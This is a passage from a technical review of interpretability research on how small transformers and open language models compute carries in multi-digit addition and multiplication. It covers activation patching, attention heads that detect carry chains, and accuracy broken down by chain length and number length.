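Such a score on random sums is weak evidence of accuracy on the longest chains. Among a million random 13-digit sums, only about three have a chain of 7 or more, so a model could get all three wrong and still pass. But the researchers also built validation problems by hand to cover the rare cases, and kept them out of the training data.

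The random seed made little difference to the addition models, unlike in Google DeepMind's 100-digit tests. But the addition models were never tested at a new length.

### Three marks for each column

Quirke and colleagues describe an algorithm in which the network marks each generating column 1, each absorbing column 0 and each passing column U, for uncertain. The exception is the units column, where a sum of 9 counts as 0 because no carry can come in.

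A combining rule then replaces each U with the verdict from the column below and leaves the other marks alone. For 555 + 448 = 1003, it works like this:

| Column | Digits | Sum | Mark | Verdict | Carry in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The carry out of the hundreds is also the leading digit of the answer, 1. If the second number is 441 instead, the units sum to 6 and are marked 0. Both U's then become 0, and the answer is 0996.

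The rule gives the same result however you group the columns, so a network doesn't have to start with the units. This helps because the network reads the second number from the highest place down. After reading the first 4 of 448, it can mark the hundreds U. After the second 4, the combined result for the hundreds and tens is still U. The 8 changes that result to 1, just before the network has to write the leading digit.

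An earlier version of the paper traces these steps in a two-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. The model marks the hundreds column when it reads the second number's hundreds digit, and the tens column when it reads the tens digit. At the units digit, it combines the marks for the tens and units. At the equals sign, it adds the marks for the two highest columns and computes the leading digit.

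Quirke and colleagues found that the network works out the leading digit early, because it writes that digit first, but adds the two digits of each later column only when it is about to write that column's answer. Their experiments ruled out a neater method they had considered, in which the network would finish all the answer digits before writing the first.

Before writing the hundreds digit, the model checks again whether the tens digits generate a carry. It uses its earlier combined result only when that differs from this direct check, which happens when the tens digits pass a carry along and the units digits generate one. Quirke and colleagues think this is because the model first learned the direct check, which is right most of the time, and later learned to correct the exceptions.

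Two-layer models added ten-digit numbers with at most about one error per million, although about 3,000 in every million random ten-digit sums have a carry chain of 4 or more. These models therefore can't be moving the carry up one column per layer. The rule looks sequential when written as a formula, because each column's result depends on the one below, but a two-layer network can't perform ten such steps in a row before it writes the leading digit.

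### Copying activity from one sum to another

Several parts of a network may contain information about a carry without affecting the answer. Ablation can show that a part matters, but it removes everything the part contributes, including information unrelated to carrying. *Activation patching* is more selective because it replaces a part's activity with activity from a run on a slightly different input. Baeumel and colleagues used a form of it in Gemma-2-9B, copying neuron activity between two sums.

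A test for the carry in 555 + 448 could go like this:

1. Choose a second sum that differs only in the carry, such as 555 + 441.
2. Run the network on 555 + 448 and save the output of one attention head.
3. Run it on 555 + 441, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
4. Check whether the leading digit changes from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat for the other heads and the feed-forward networks.

If the leading digit changes, the copied output was enough to produce the carry. Copying in the other direction, from 555 + 441 into 555 + 448, tests whether the original output was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these two tests can give different results. If two heads supply the same carry and either is enough, replacing one in the run with the carry doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies it, but copying one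 into the run without the carry does. If the carry needs both heads at once, replacing either one changes the answer, and copying only one into the run without the carry doesn't.

The carry rule contains both an *or* and an *and*, so testing in only one direction could miss some of the parts involved.

Patching is also limited because it finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two inputs. This pair would not reveal a head that recognizes passing columns, because the tens and hundreds are passing in both sums. A successful patch late in the network may also simply deliver a carry that earlier parts have already worked out.

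### The circuit in the accurate models

Quirke and colleagues searched all the accurate models for parts that could do each job in the algorithm, and found the same basic circuit in every one. They are highly confident in this finding, but it shows only that the right parts are present. They also ran ablations on all the accurate models. Some of the more detailed tests covered addition models of five sizes, from 5 to 13 digits, while others used only 6- and 8-digit examples.

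Principal component analysis gave some support for the three marks, as the outputs of several parts of the network fell into three groups, matching columns that generate, pass or absorb a carry. Swapping activity between sums showed that parts of this kind affect the answer. In the five-digit model, for instance, the head that reads the two units digits supplied a carry that the network used for the hundreds digit and every digit above it.

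In a broader test, the researchers kept only the parts of the network on their map. The network retained 0.94 of its accuracy, compared with 0.00 when they kept random parts instead, so the map contains most of what the network needs for addition. This result would be stronger evidence about cascades if the test sums contained many of them. Even at 13 digits, only about 5 percent of random sums have a chain of length 3 or more, so a circuit could score about 0.94 on random sums while failing on nearly all the sums with such chains.

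The part that combines the marks switches between "no carry" and "carry" with little in between. This should help with long chains by keeping the carry from fading along the way, as it may have done in the Neural GPUs.

Some heads were redundant, so removing one did not necessarily cause errors, which makes it harder to tell exactly what each part does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem in language models, where backup heads take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

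The delay before the resolved carry appeared also grew from two tokens to three when the numbers were longer. So the models share an algorithm, but its timing depends on the number of digits.

Quirke and colleagues have not established which head selects the deciding digit, the one in the nearest column that isn't uncertain. This gap is significant because finding that column is what makes a long chain difficult. They can show that the network marks the columns and produces a resolved carry, but not exactly how it gets from one to the other. *Path patching*, which replaces only the signal passing from one part of the network to another, might help explain this step.

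The same method works for subtraction. In 5442 − 1445 = 3997, the units column must borrow because 2 is less than 5. The tens and hundreds columns each have two equal digits, so they pass the borrow on, just as a column that sums to 9 passes on a carry. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an accurate addition model into larger models and trained those on 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. In one of them, 48 of the working parts came from the addition model. After training, 42 of these still helped with addition, and 40 also helped with subtraction when the answer was positive.

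However, starting with a working circuit did not guarantee accuracy. One 11-digit model that began this way made 11,066 addition errors per million, while another, trained from scratch, made none.

### One digit count per model

In *QuantaMaths*, the published collection of these models, Quirke labels each one with the number of digits it handles. A six-digit model was trained and tested on six-digit problems. The models for longer numbers were separately trained networks, so their scores don't show that any network extended what it had learned to a new length.

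The enriched training data also included long cascades, so of the four combinations of digit count and chain length, these results cover only the one where both are familiar. They show that small transformers can learn long carry chains at positions they have seen, but not that a model trained on chains of up to 5 could handle a chain of 8, even in numbers of the same length.

Some evidence suggests that the circuits would not transfer easily to longer numbers. Among the models that Quirke and colleagues trained from scratch on both addition and subtraction, the five-digit model used 45 combinations of attention head and token position, while the 13-digit model used 197. Longer numbers need more combinations because each column needs its own marks, and a model trained only on five digits has never had to mark a sixth column or fit its mark into the sequence.

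If a two-layer transformer fails on a ten-column carry chain in numbers longer than those it was trained on, the number of layers alone can't explain the failure, because other two-layer transformers have learned to add ten-digit numbers almost perfectly. The model may have had too few examples of long chains, or the new positions may have disrupted its search for the deciding column.

### Spaces between the digits of a product

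Carrying is harder in multiplication, because each column adds up several products and the carry can be much larger than 1. For output column c, counting from the units as column 0, the rule is:

answer digit = (S_c + carry in) mod 10

carry out = (S_c + carry in) divided by 10, rounded down

S_c is the sum of the digit products that belong in column c, where each product multiplies one digit from each number. For 47 × 36, the units column is 7 × 6 = 42, so you write 2 and carry 4. The tens column is 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45, and the carry makes it 49, so you write 9 and carry 4 again. The hundreds column is 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, so you write 16, and the answer is 1692.

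Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. The models had six layers and 4.8 million parameters, and trained on a million examples. As in the addition study, the researchers oversampled cases with many carries.

Putting a space between adjacent digits greatly improved accuracy. Three runs with the spaces got 89, 80 and 78 percent of the answers exactly right, while the only run without them got 1 percent. A model that could write out its working reached 100 percent, so the hard part was doing the whole calculation internally.

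A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces between the answer digits, the position that holds one digit also has to predict the next. Spaces let the model prepare each digit at a position that holds no digit. Satariyan and colleagues call this position the digit's *prediction slot* and think that having it free could be why the spaces help.

The models with spaces learned the outermost digits of the answer first and the two middle digits last. The middle columns combine more products and receive larger carries. Most of the errors remaining at the end of training were also in the middle, and nearly all were off by exactly 1. A carry that was off by one would cause this, but so would a slight error in representing the digit itself, since the model arranges the digits in a circle with neighbouring values side by side.

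The carry also has a circular arrangement. Satariyan and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the position where it predicts the thousands digit, across many problems. After the fourth layer, the activations formed a ring ordered by the size of the incoming carry, which ranged from 0 to 30. After the sixth and last layer, they were grouped by answer digit instead, apparently because the model had used the carry to work out the digit.

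Activation patching showed that this information affects the answer. The researchers took problems with a carry of 10 into the thousands column and copied in activations from problems with a carry of 5. They matched each pair as closely as possible on the column's sum before the carry. If that sum is 42, for example, a carry of 10 gives 52 and the digit 2, while a carry of 5 gives 47 and the digit 7. A successful patch should change the digit from 2 to 7.

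Replacing the activity at the prediction slot alone produced the expected digit in 46 percent of cases after the third layer, 67 percent after the fourth and 84 percent after the fifth. In the first two layers, no position had an effect above 11 percent. Replacing the activity after the last layer would prove little, because the activity there determines the digit directly. The matching was essential. In a similar test on the next column up, copying an unmatched average produced the expected digit only about 10 percent of the time.

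The carry reached the ten-thousands digit less directly. It first had an effect at the prediction slot of the hundred-thousands digit, which the model writes earlier and which depends on the same carry. Some of the effect later moved to the ten-thousands digit's slot. The researchers did not identify the attention heads that move it.

Because the matched pairs have the same column sums, a successful patch could be transferring either the carry or the total after the carry has been added. Satariyan and colleagues suggest using pairs whose column sums end in different digits to tell these apart.

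*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes another case in which better training overcame the same difficulty, as the enriched data did for addition. Standard training settled on a solution that lacked the necessary links between distant digits. The model learned to multiply after the researchers added a second training goal, predicting the running sum.

It is less certain that the spaces helped with carrying itself. They give the model extra positions in which to compute, but they may also make the digits easier to align. Satariyan and colleagues propose testing spaces only in the answer, spaces only in the two input numbers, and a different filler token. If most of the gain came from spaces in the input numbers, better alignment would be a more likely explanation than extra positions for computing the carry.

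## Attention heads and carry chains in open language models

Language models learn addition from the sums in their training text, where long carry chains are probably rare. Wang and colleagues looked for the parts that handle carries in four open models: Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma2-2B. All four read and write numbers one digit at a time, starting with the largest place.

### Sums that differ only in whether a carry arrives

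Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of sum. A *CC* sum contains a real carry chain. An *OC* sum has the same row of passing columns, but the column to their right is absorbing, so no carry enters the row. For chain length 2, a pair might be:

CC: 445 + 357 = 802

OC: 445 + 352 = 797

At length 1 there are no passing columns, and the neighbouring column settles the carry by itself.

Mistral-7B got 99.2 percent of CC sums right at chain length 1, 30.0 percent at length 4 and 17.9 percent at length 10. It did much better on the long OC sums. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart and guessed evenly would get about half of each right, so Mistral was mostly answering as if no carry would arrive. Testing it only on OC sums would give the false impression that it can detect whether a carry comes through a long row of 9s.

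Longer carry chains may not be the only cause of the fall from 99.2 to 17.9 percent, because the numbers grew as well. A chain of length d and the column that receives its carry take up d + 1 columns, so the numbers need at least 2 digits at length 1, 5 at length 4 and 11 at length 10. Comparing CC with OC is more useful because both kinds of sum have the same number of digits at each chain length. Trouble finding the matching digits should lower both scores, so only a problem with the carry explains why the CC score fell so much further.

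The two labels also help explain why the paper reports higher shares of harder random sums than the probability formula gives for real chains. Counting CC and OC cases of length 2 or more together gives 18, 61 and 86 percent for 3, 10 and 20 digits, close to the paper's 17, 56 and 86, so its figures almost certainly include both. Counting both is a fair way to measure how many sums require looking past the neighbouring column, but it overstates how many have a carry that travels.

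### One strong head at length 1, none at length 2

To find the parts responsible, Wang and colleagues used activation patching on one attention head at a time and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A single head in Mistral-7B had an effect of 0.521 at chain length 1, but no head had an effect above 0.023 at length 2.

They then checked whether longer numbers alone would weaken the heads. They put extra digits in front of the numbers, behind them, or both, choosing digits that formed no carry chains of their own. For example, 445 + 357 becomes 2144552 + 3235715, which still has a chain of length 2. These are the largest effects of any single head:

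| Model and chain length | No extra digits | In front | Behind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, length 1 | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Mistral-7B, length 2 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Llama2-7B, length 1 | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.321 |
| Llama2-7B, length 2 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.034 |

At length 1, each block of padding had two digits, and at length 2 it had four. The extra digits made almost no difference, while one passing column cut the effect by a factor of about 23 in Mistral and 9 in Llama2. Chain length, rather than the number of digits, therefore weakens these heads, at least in numbers of this size. The control did not include 20-digit numbers, and it measured the heads' influence rather than the accuracy of the answers.

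A model can represent the carry even if each head has only a weak effect on its own. In the one-digit lookahead tests by Baeumel and colleagues, Mistral-7B evidently used the units digits at least some of the time. At length 2, several heads may each contribute a little of the information, which patching one head at a time would largely miss. The two most influential heads were different at length 2, but they were the same two with every kind of padding, so their small effect is probably not just noise.

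At length 1, the heads seem to do little besides carrying. When Wang and colleagues set the output of the top two heads to zero, the models usually added each column without the carry. Such a model would start the answer to 25 + 17 with a 3 instead of a 4. The carry was omitted in 97.8 percent of 500 cases for Mistral-7B, 98.3 percent for Llama2-7B and 99.4 percent for Gemma-7B. The figures were similar at lengths 4 and 10, but they are less informative there because the intact Mistral already missed most of those carries.

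Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a similar separation in Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token. They identified groups of feed-forward neurons that respond to the digits of a single column, then copied one group's activity from one sum into another. Copying the units group from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231 = 578 mostly raised the probability of 572, which has the new units digit but lacks the carry from 7 + 5. The probability of 582, which includes the carry, rose much less. They did not examine attention heads, so the missing carry information may well pass through heads like those in Mistral.

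The feed-forward networks still contribute to carrying in Wang and colleagues' models. Patching these networks changed the answer mostly when they were in early layers, and the effect nearly vanished when the researchers held the top two heads at their original activity. The early layers apparently prepare information about the digits, which the heads then move to the position where the model produces the answer. In Llama2-7B, the internal vectors for sums with and without a carry were mixed after layer 12 and clearly separated after layer 13, the earliest layer with a head that the researchers identified as important by patching.

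It is less clear what the heads transmit. Wang and colleagues found similar heads when they patched between two OC sums, neither of which has a carry, so the heads may transmit information about the size of the digits as well as whether to carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that patching did not isolate a simple carry signal in an open model that writes out its working, though the experiment used only 15 pairs of problems.

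### A noisy estimate of the carry

A carry signal that comes in degrees would help explain why longer chains are so much harder. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that language models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. Their *carry potential* treats the columns to the right as a decimal fraction:

potential = (sum of the next column) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + ...

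The whole-number part of the potential is the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 445 + 357, the potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 445 + 352, it is 0.9 + 0.07 = 0.97, so the carry is 0. A small error in the estimated potential would change either carry.

Each extra passing column makes the margin ten times smaller. If the generating column of a chain of length d sums to s, and it is the units column, the potential is

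1 + (s − 10) / 10^d

With s = 12, the potential is 1.2 at length 1, 1.02 at length 2 and 1.0002 at length 4. By length 4, the two sums of a pair are almost indistinguishable.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole number and least common about halfway between two whole numbers. This pattern matched what random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 would produce. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern. The researchers also changed Qwen3-4B's output by pushing its final-layer activity in the direction associated with a larger carry. Answers near a boundary flipped with a smaller push.

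If noise of that size also applied to sums of two three-digit numbers, a model should get about 68 percent of hundreds digits right when the tens digits produce a carry, and about 80 percent when they sum to 9 and no carry comes from the units. Baeumel and colleagues reported 68 and 75 percent for Gemma-2-2B. The close match may be partly luck, because the noise estimate comes from another model and a harder task.

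Besides noise, Mistral must have a bias towards leaving the carry out on long chains, because it got far fewer than half of the long CC sums right. Noise alone would cause errors in both directions and bring CC and OC accuracy towards 50 percent.

Transformers don't have to carry in this imprecise way. Wen and colleagues examined one of the addition-only models that Quirke and colleagues trained, and found the same pattern of errors before training finished. In the fully trained version, the internal vectors formed more isolated groups, with less ambiguity between neighbouring digits.

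### Directing attention to the deciding column

Wang and colleagues next tried to correct the carries in the original models without training them further. Before the model writes each digit, a short program inspects the columns to the right:

1. If the next column is absorbing, the program removes the attention to its two digits.
2. If the next column is generating, it adjusts the attention to those digits to match the heads that patching had identified.
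3. If the next column is passing, it moves right until it finds a column that is not, and treats that column in the same way.

For the hundreds digit of 445 + 357, the program skips the tens and directs attention to the 5 and 7 in the units. The program therefore does the hardest part of the task, which is finding the nearest column that isn't passing. The experiment shows that Mistral can often use the carry once its attention has been directed to the right column, but not that it can find that column itself.

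These are Mistral-7B's exact-match scores on random sums. The last column estimates how accurate each answer digit would have to be to produce the re-weighted score, if errors were independent:

| Digits | Original attention | Re-weighted attention | Implied accuracy per digit after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 72.5% | 96.8% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 38.2% | 95.3% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% | 93.7% |
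| 40 | 0% | 4.6% | 92.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 1.1% | 91.4% |
| 60 | 0% | 0.2% | 90.3% |

The paper's main result is the gain at 20 digits, from 2 to 38 percent according to the abstract. Gemma-7B improved from 0.08 to 4.3 percent at that length. The paper prints two conflicting sets of 10-digit scores for Llama2-7B, though accuracy rises in both. Re-weighting slightly lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on two- and three-digit sums, where it had made few mistakes.

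The remedy has almost stopped working by 60 digits. Longer numbers give the model more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the decline. If its accuracy per digit had stayed at the 10-digit level, Mistral would have scored about 14 percent at 60 digits instead of 0.2 percent. Something other than locating the carry must therefore get harder as the numbers grow.

Wang and colleagues sorted Mistral's wrong answers on random sums of 5, 10, 15 and 20 digits into missed carries, extra carries, alignment errors and mistakes in adding a single column. Missed carries were the most common error in short numbers, but most errors in long numbers were alignment errors.

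The unmodified scores fit the same account. About 39 percent of random 10-digit sums have no passing column above the units. Mistral got 48 percent of 10-digit sums right, so passing columns could in principle explain all its failures at that length. About 14 percent of 20-digit sums have no such column, but Mistral got only 3 percent of 20-digit sums right, so it must have failed on many sums in which the neighbouring column settles every carry.

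Both explanations are thus correct for the same model, since carrying is the main problem in short numbers and alignment is the main problem in long ones. The alignment errors are not necessarily failures on unseen positions, though, because Mistral's training text may have included a few 20-digit sums.

### Two heads that find a distant carry

Gemma2-2B learned a better method from further training on long carry chains. Wang and colleagues used a mixture of 30 percent CC sums, 30 percent OC sums and 40 percent random sums. Because CC and OC sums were equally common, assuming a carry after every row of 9s would have been wrong about half the time. Zhou and colleagues' balanced training did not guard against this shortcut.

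The model kept the original method for chains of length 1 and 2, attending to the columns just to the right of the digit being computed. For longer chains, a new pair of heads appeared. In 233331 + 366671 = 600002, for example, the tens (3 + 7) generate a carry that passes through three columns and raises the leading digit from 5 to 6. Just before the model writes that digit, the *target head* puts most of its attention on the 7, skipping the three columns in between.

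An earlier *detection head* works while the model is still reading the second number. It connects each digit of that number with the matching digit of the first. Wang and colleagues suspect that it checks whether the pair sums to more than 9 and passes this information to the target head. Removing the detection head did disrupt the target head's attention. These are the scores on CC sums for a model trained on chains of up to 10:

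| Heads removed | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Detection head | 100% | 100% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Target head | 100% | 100% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Both | 100% | 99.5% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Random heads | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 90.5% |

With either head removed, the model got little more than half of the long chains right, but it still got the short ones right. Removing both heads was only slightly worse than removing one, as you would expect if the target head depends on the detection head. After the same kind of training, Llama2-7B developed a similar pair in layers 7 and 24.

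This is close to the lookup that lets a transformer handle a carry chain without moving the carry one column at a time. The target head may also select the digit that decides the carry, a step that Quirke and colleagues could not locate in their small models.

### Chains longer than any in training

The new method didn't extend to longer chains. Accuracy on CC sums dropped sharply once the chain was longer than any in the CC and OC training sums. Accuracy on OC sums dropped too, so the model wasn't always predicting a carry or always predicting none, either of which would have kept one of the two scores high. In the model trained on chains of up to 10, patching at length 12 found no head with a substantial effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had not formed heads able to retrieve a carry from that distance.

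Running out of layers is unlikely to cause the failures. The target head reaches the column where the carry starts in one step, so a carry chain of 12 shouldn't need more layers than a chain of 10.

Unseen digit places are also an unlikely cause, because the random training sums had up to 80 digits, and a chain of 12 plus the column that receives its carry takes up only 13. The model could not have learned much about such chains from the random sums either. Wang and colleagues generated 400,000 random sums for each chain length in the training set. Even if every sum had 80 digits, a set of 400,000 would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of containing a chain of 11 or more, and ten such sets would have about a 1 in 80 chance.

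For the model trained on chains of up to 10, this is therefore mostly a test of unseen chains at familiar digit places, a combination that ordinary length tests leave out. The failure is good evidence that chain length alone can limit a model. The separation is less clean with a lower limit. If the CC and OC sums stopped at length 5, a set of 400,000 random 80-digit sums would still include about 135 chains of 6 or more.

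The paper gives the range of the random numbers, from 10 to 10^79, but not the distribution of their lengths, which affects how familiar the positions were to the model. If every value was equally likely, about nine in ten numbers had 79 digits, and random sums of 13 or 30 digits almost never occurred. Training would then have covered every digit place, but perhaps not every distance between matching digits. Choosing each length equally often would have covered both.

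Longer chains also require the target head to attend further from the column it is computing than it ever had to in training. More random sums of the same length wouldn't train it to do this, because they almost never contain a carry from so far away.

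## Recent language models scored by length and carry pattern

Wang and colleagues examined language models from 2023 and 2024. Three studies from 2026 looked at newer models and compared their mistakes with the length of the numbers, the pattern of carries, or both.

### A grid of number length and carry run

The most direct comparison is in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. It covers Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from late 2025. The model's developers published a copy after each stage of *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns to prefer the better of two answers, and finally gets a reward for answers that a program can check.

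The test had 128 sums at each number length (2, 4 and 6 digits). Each sum appeared in two prompts, one asking for only the answer and one for step-by-step working. The scores form a grid, with a row for each number length and a column for each "carry-chain length". Here that term means the length of the longest carry run, or sequence of consecutive carries, so 9999 + 1 and 9999 + 9999 both count as 4.

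Some cells have to be empty because a run can't have more columns than the numbers have digits. With runs of 0 to 6, that removes six of the 21 cells, and only runs of 0, 1 and 2 can occur at all three lengths. These are the averages across each row, with every filled cell counting equally:

| Training stage | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 97% | 78% | 64% |
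| Preferring better answers | 98% | 75% | 55% |
| Rewards for checked answers | 100% | 82% | 70% |

Accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, but within a given length it doesn't fall steadily as the run of carries grows. Long runs are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the decline, even though the six-digit row includes runs too long to fit in shorter numbers.

Longer sums give a model more chances to make a mistake, which explains part of the drop in accuracy. If the first-stage model's error rate per column had stayed the same, its 78 percent accuracy at four digits would have fallen to about 69 percent at six, not far above the actual 64. But its 97 percent at two digits would have fallen only to 91 percent at six, so something else must separate the two-digit sums from the rest. Familiarity with the two-digit sums may be part of the explanation. A search of the published post-training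 data found 76 of the 98 different two-digit equations in the test, but only one of the four-digit equations and none of the six-digit ones.

### Four kinds of constructed sum

Half the sums at each length were random, with a balanced number of carries. The other half came from four sets of 16:

- no carry at all
- one isolated carry
- a carry through every digit
- digit patterns that suggest carrying but contain no long chain

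A sum like 4545 + 5454 = 9999 would fit the last description, because every column is passing but no carry ever arrives.

All three versions of the model scored highest on sums with a carry through every digit, at 97 to 100 percent, and lowest on the misleading patterns, at 66 to 74 percent. A tendency to add a carry after a row of 9s would produce this result. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias, toward leaving the carry out.

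But the makeup of the sets suggests a simpler explanation. Only 98 of the 128 equations at each length were different, which is the number you would get if two of the four sets each repeated a single equation 16 times. The only four-digit equation that also appeared in the post-training data was 9999 + 1 = 10000. If the set with a carry through every digit consisted mostly of that sum, its near-perfect score shows that Olmo can give the number after 9999, but is little evidence of how it handles carry chains in general.

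A better test would have many different sums for each chain length, all with the same number of digits. *The Confidence Shortcut* uses a similar design to test another type of language model, with 500 sums of 32-digit numbers for each minimum length of a run of passing columns.

### Writing the carries down

A model that writes out its working can avoid resolving a long carry chain all at once, much as a model that writes the units digit first can. For 2657 + 1345 = 4002, it can write that 7 + 5 makes 12, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 1, and on the next line that 5 + 4 + 1 makes 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is again 1. A longer chain repeats this step, but the model still has to find the right two digits for each line.

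Olmo seems to use the carries it writes. In an experiment on four-digit sums, blocking its attention to the step that applied a carry had little more effect than blocking a random step, perhaps because the previous step also stated the carry. Blocking both steps cut the final version's accuracy from 93 to 54 percent, while blocking a random pair cut it to 79 percent. Other digits changed too, so the missing carry may not have been the only problem.

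Changing the carry inside the network was much less successful. Activation patching on 64 pairs of sums that differed in one carry never produced the complete answer that the changed carry should have given.

Written working can also lead a model to repeat a mistake. On ten problems, the first-stage model gave the right answer directly but reached a wrong one when it wrote out its steps. When given those steps again, it repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the final version did so seven times.

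Among sums where both prompts produced a finished response, writing out the steps raised accuracy from 79 to 84 percent in the first stage and from 87 to 93 percent in the last, and lowered it slightly in the middle stage. Only the gain in the last stage was statistically significant. The grid combines both prompts, so it can't show whether carry runs matter less when the model writes out its steps. It also leaves out responses that reached 2,048 tokens without finishing. The final version finished both responses for only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums, so its 70 percent accuracy at that length probably overstates how well it handles longer numbers.

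Asking for the units digit first lowered accuracy in all three versions, from 82 to 23 percent in the first stage, 79 to 44 in the second and 86 to 57 in the third. The units-first sums were a separate random sample, without the constructed sets, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the first-stage model must have scored at least 63 percent on the random sums in ordinary order even if it got every constructed sum right.

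This is consistent with the earlier finding that reversed order makes carrying easier. The small transformers that benefited had trained on reversed answers, whereas Olmo had to follow an unfamiliar instruction. Olmo's tokens can also hold several digits, which makes it harder to write a number backwards.

### Errors in sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues tested much longer sums. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they gave each model 100 random sums and asked for just the answer. Their models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

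| Model | Released | Digits per token | Errors due to misalignment or close carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell much further as the numbers got longer. Bie and colleagues plot these scores without listing them, but their error counts suggest that the six models together got roughly a third to a half of their 60,000 sums wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short program. It still failed when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

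Among the leading models, most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. So neither sequence length nor carry-chain depth explains the failures of all these models, even though they were released in the same year.

To count as misaligned, an answer had to match at least the first six digits of the sum you would get by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test only about 0.002 percent of the time. The sizes of the shifts suggest that the models misaligned the numbers by one token. Gemini and Gemma, which read one digit per token, were usually off by one place, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which read up to three digits per token, were most often off by three.

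GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Because its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, a 20-digit number ends in a token with only two digits, while a 21-digit number fills seven tokens exactly. Neither carry chains nor the number of chances to make a mistake would make 21-digit sums easier than 20-digit ones.

### What counts as a close carry

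In a *close carry*, the column to the right totals 9, just too little to produce a carry, or 10, just enough to produce one. These totals include any carry into that column. Bie and colleagues classify the first wrong digit from the left as a close-carry error if it is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if it is one too low and that column totals 10.

Close carries overlap with passing columns but are not the same:

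| Digits in the column | Carry in | Total | Kind of column | Share of all columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3 | 1 | 9 | absorbing | 4.5% |
| 5 + 4 | 0 | 9 | passing | 5% |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | passing | 5% |
| 6 + 4 | 0 | 10 | generating | 4.5% |

Each share covers all digit pairs with the same sum in long random numbers. The shares add up to 19 percent, close to the roughly 20 percent that Bie and colleagues give. Only about a quarter of close carries involve a carry that has come through a passing column. In the first and last rows, the two digits alone determine the outgoing carry, so an error there is not a failure on a long chain. A high share of close-carry errors therefore shows trouble with carrying, but not necessarily with chain length.

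### Fifteen close carries in every sum

Bie and colleagues then asked whether one close-carry error makes others more likely. In their model of the process, every close carry has the same probability p of going wrong, whatever happened at the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and kept only those that the model got right or failed with a close-carry error. They then counted how many close carries the model had handled correctly before its first mistake. If errors are independent and each close carry has probability p of error, the chance of exactly i successes before the first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The first mistake is therefore most likely at the first close carry and slightly less likely at each later one. For each model, they chose p to match the overall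 error rate.

The counts often followed this pattern closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, probably because they were generally more accurate on the lowest digits.

This supports the idea that longer sums are harder partly because they contain more chances for error. With p at 5 percent, a model that made no other mistakes would get about 83 percent of random 20-digit sums right but only about 38 percent of 100-digit sums, even though it handled a single carry equally well at both lengths.

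However, nearly all the selected sums were long, so the test doesn't show whether p stays the same as numbers get longer. It also doesn't rule out an effect of chain length. Suppose a model failed on one in five passing columns that receive a carry and handled every other close carry correctly. Its average error rate would be about 5 percent, and its first mistakes would follow much the same pattern, because random sums scatter these columns fairly evenly. Comparing p for the four kinds of close carry, at both 20 and 75 digits, would test both possibilities.

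### Working out which carry the model used

Wen and colleagues' carry potential gives a reason why close carries are hard. When you add two numbers, the next column totals 9 or 10 exactly when the potential is between 0.9 and 1.1, within 0.1 of the point where the carry changes. If a model's estimate of the potential has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 98 percent of its carry errors should be at close carries. Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors were much more common than other combinations of digit error and column total, though in different models.

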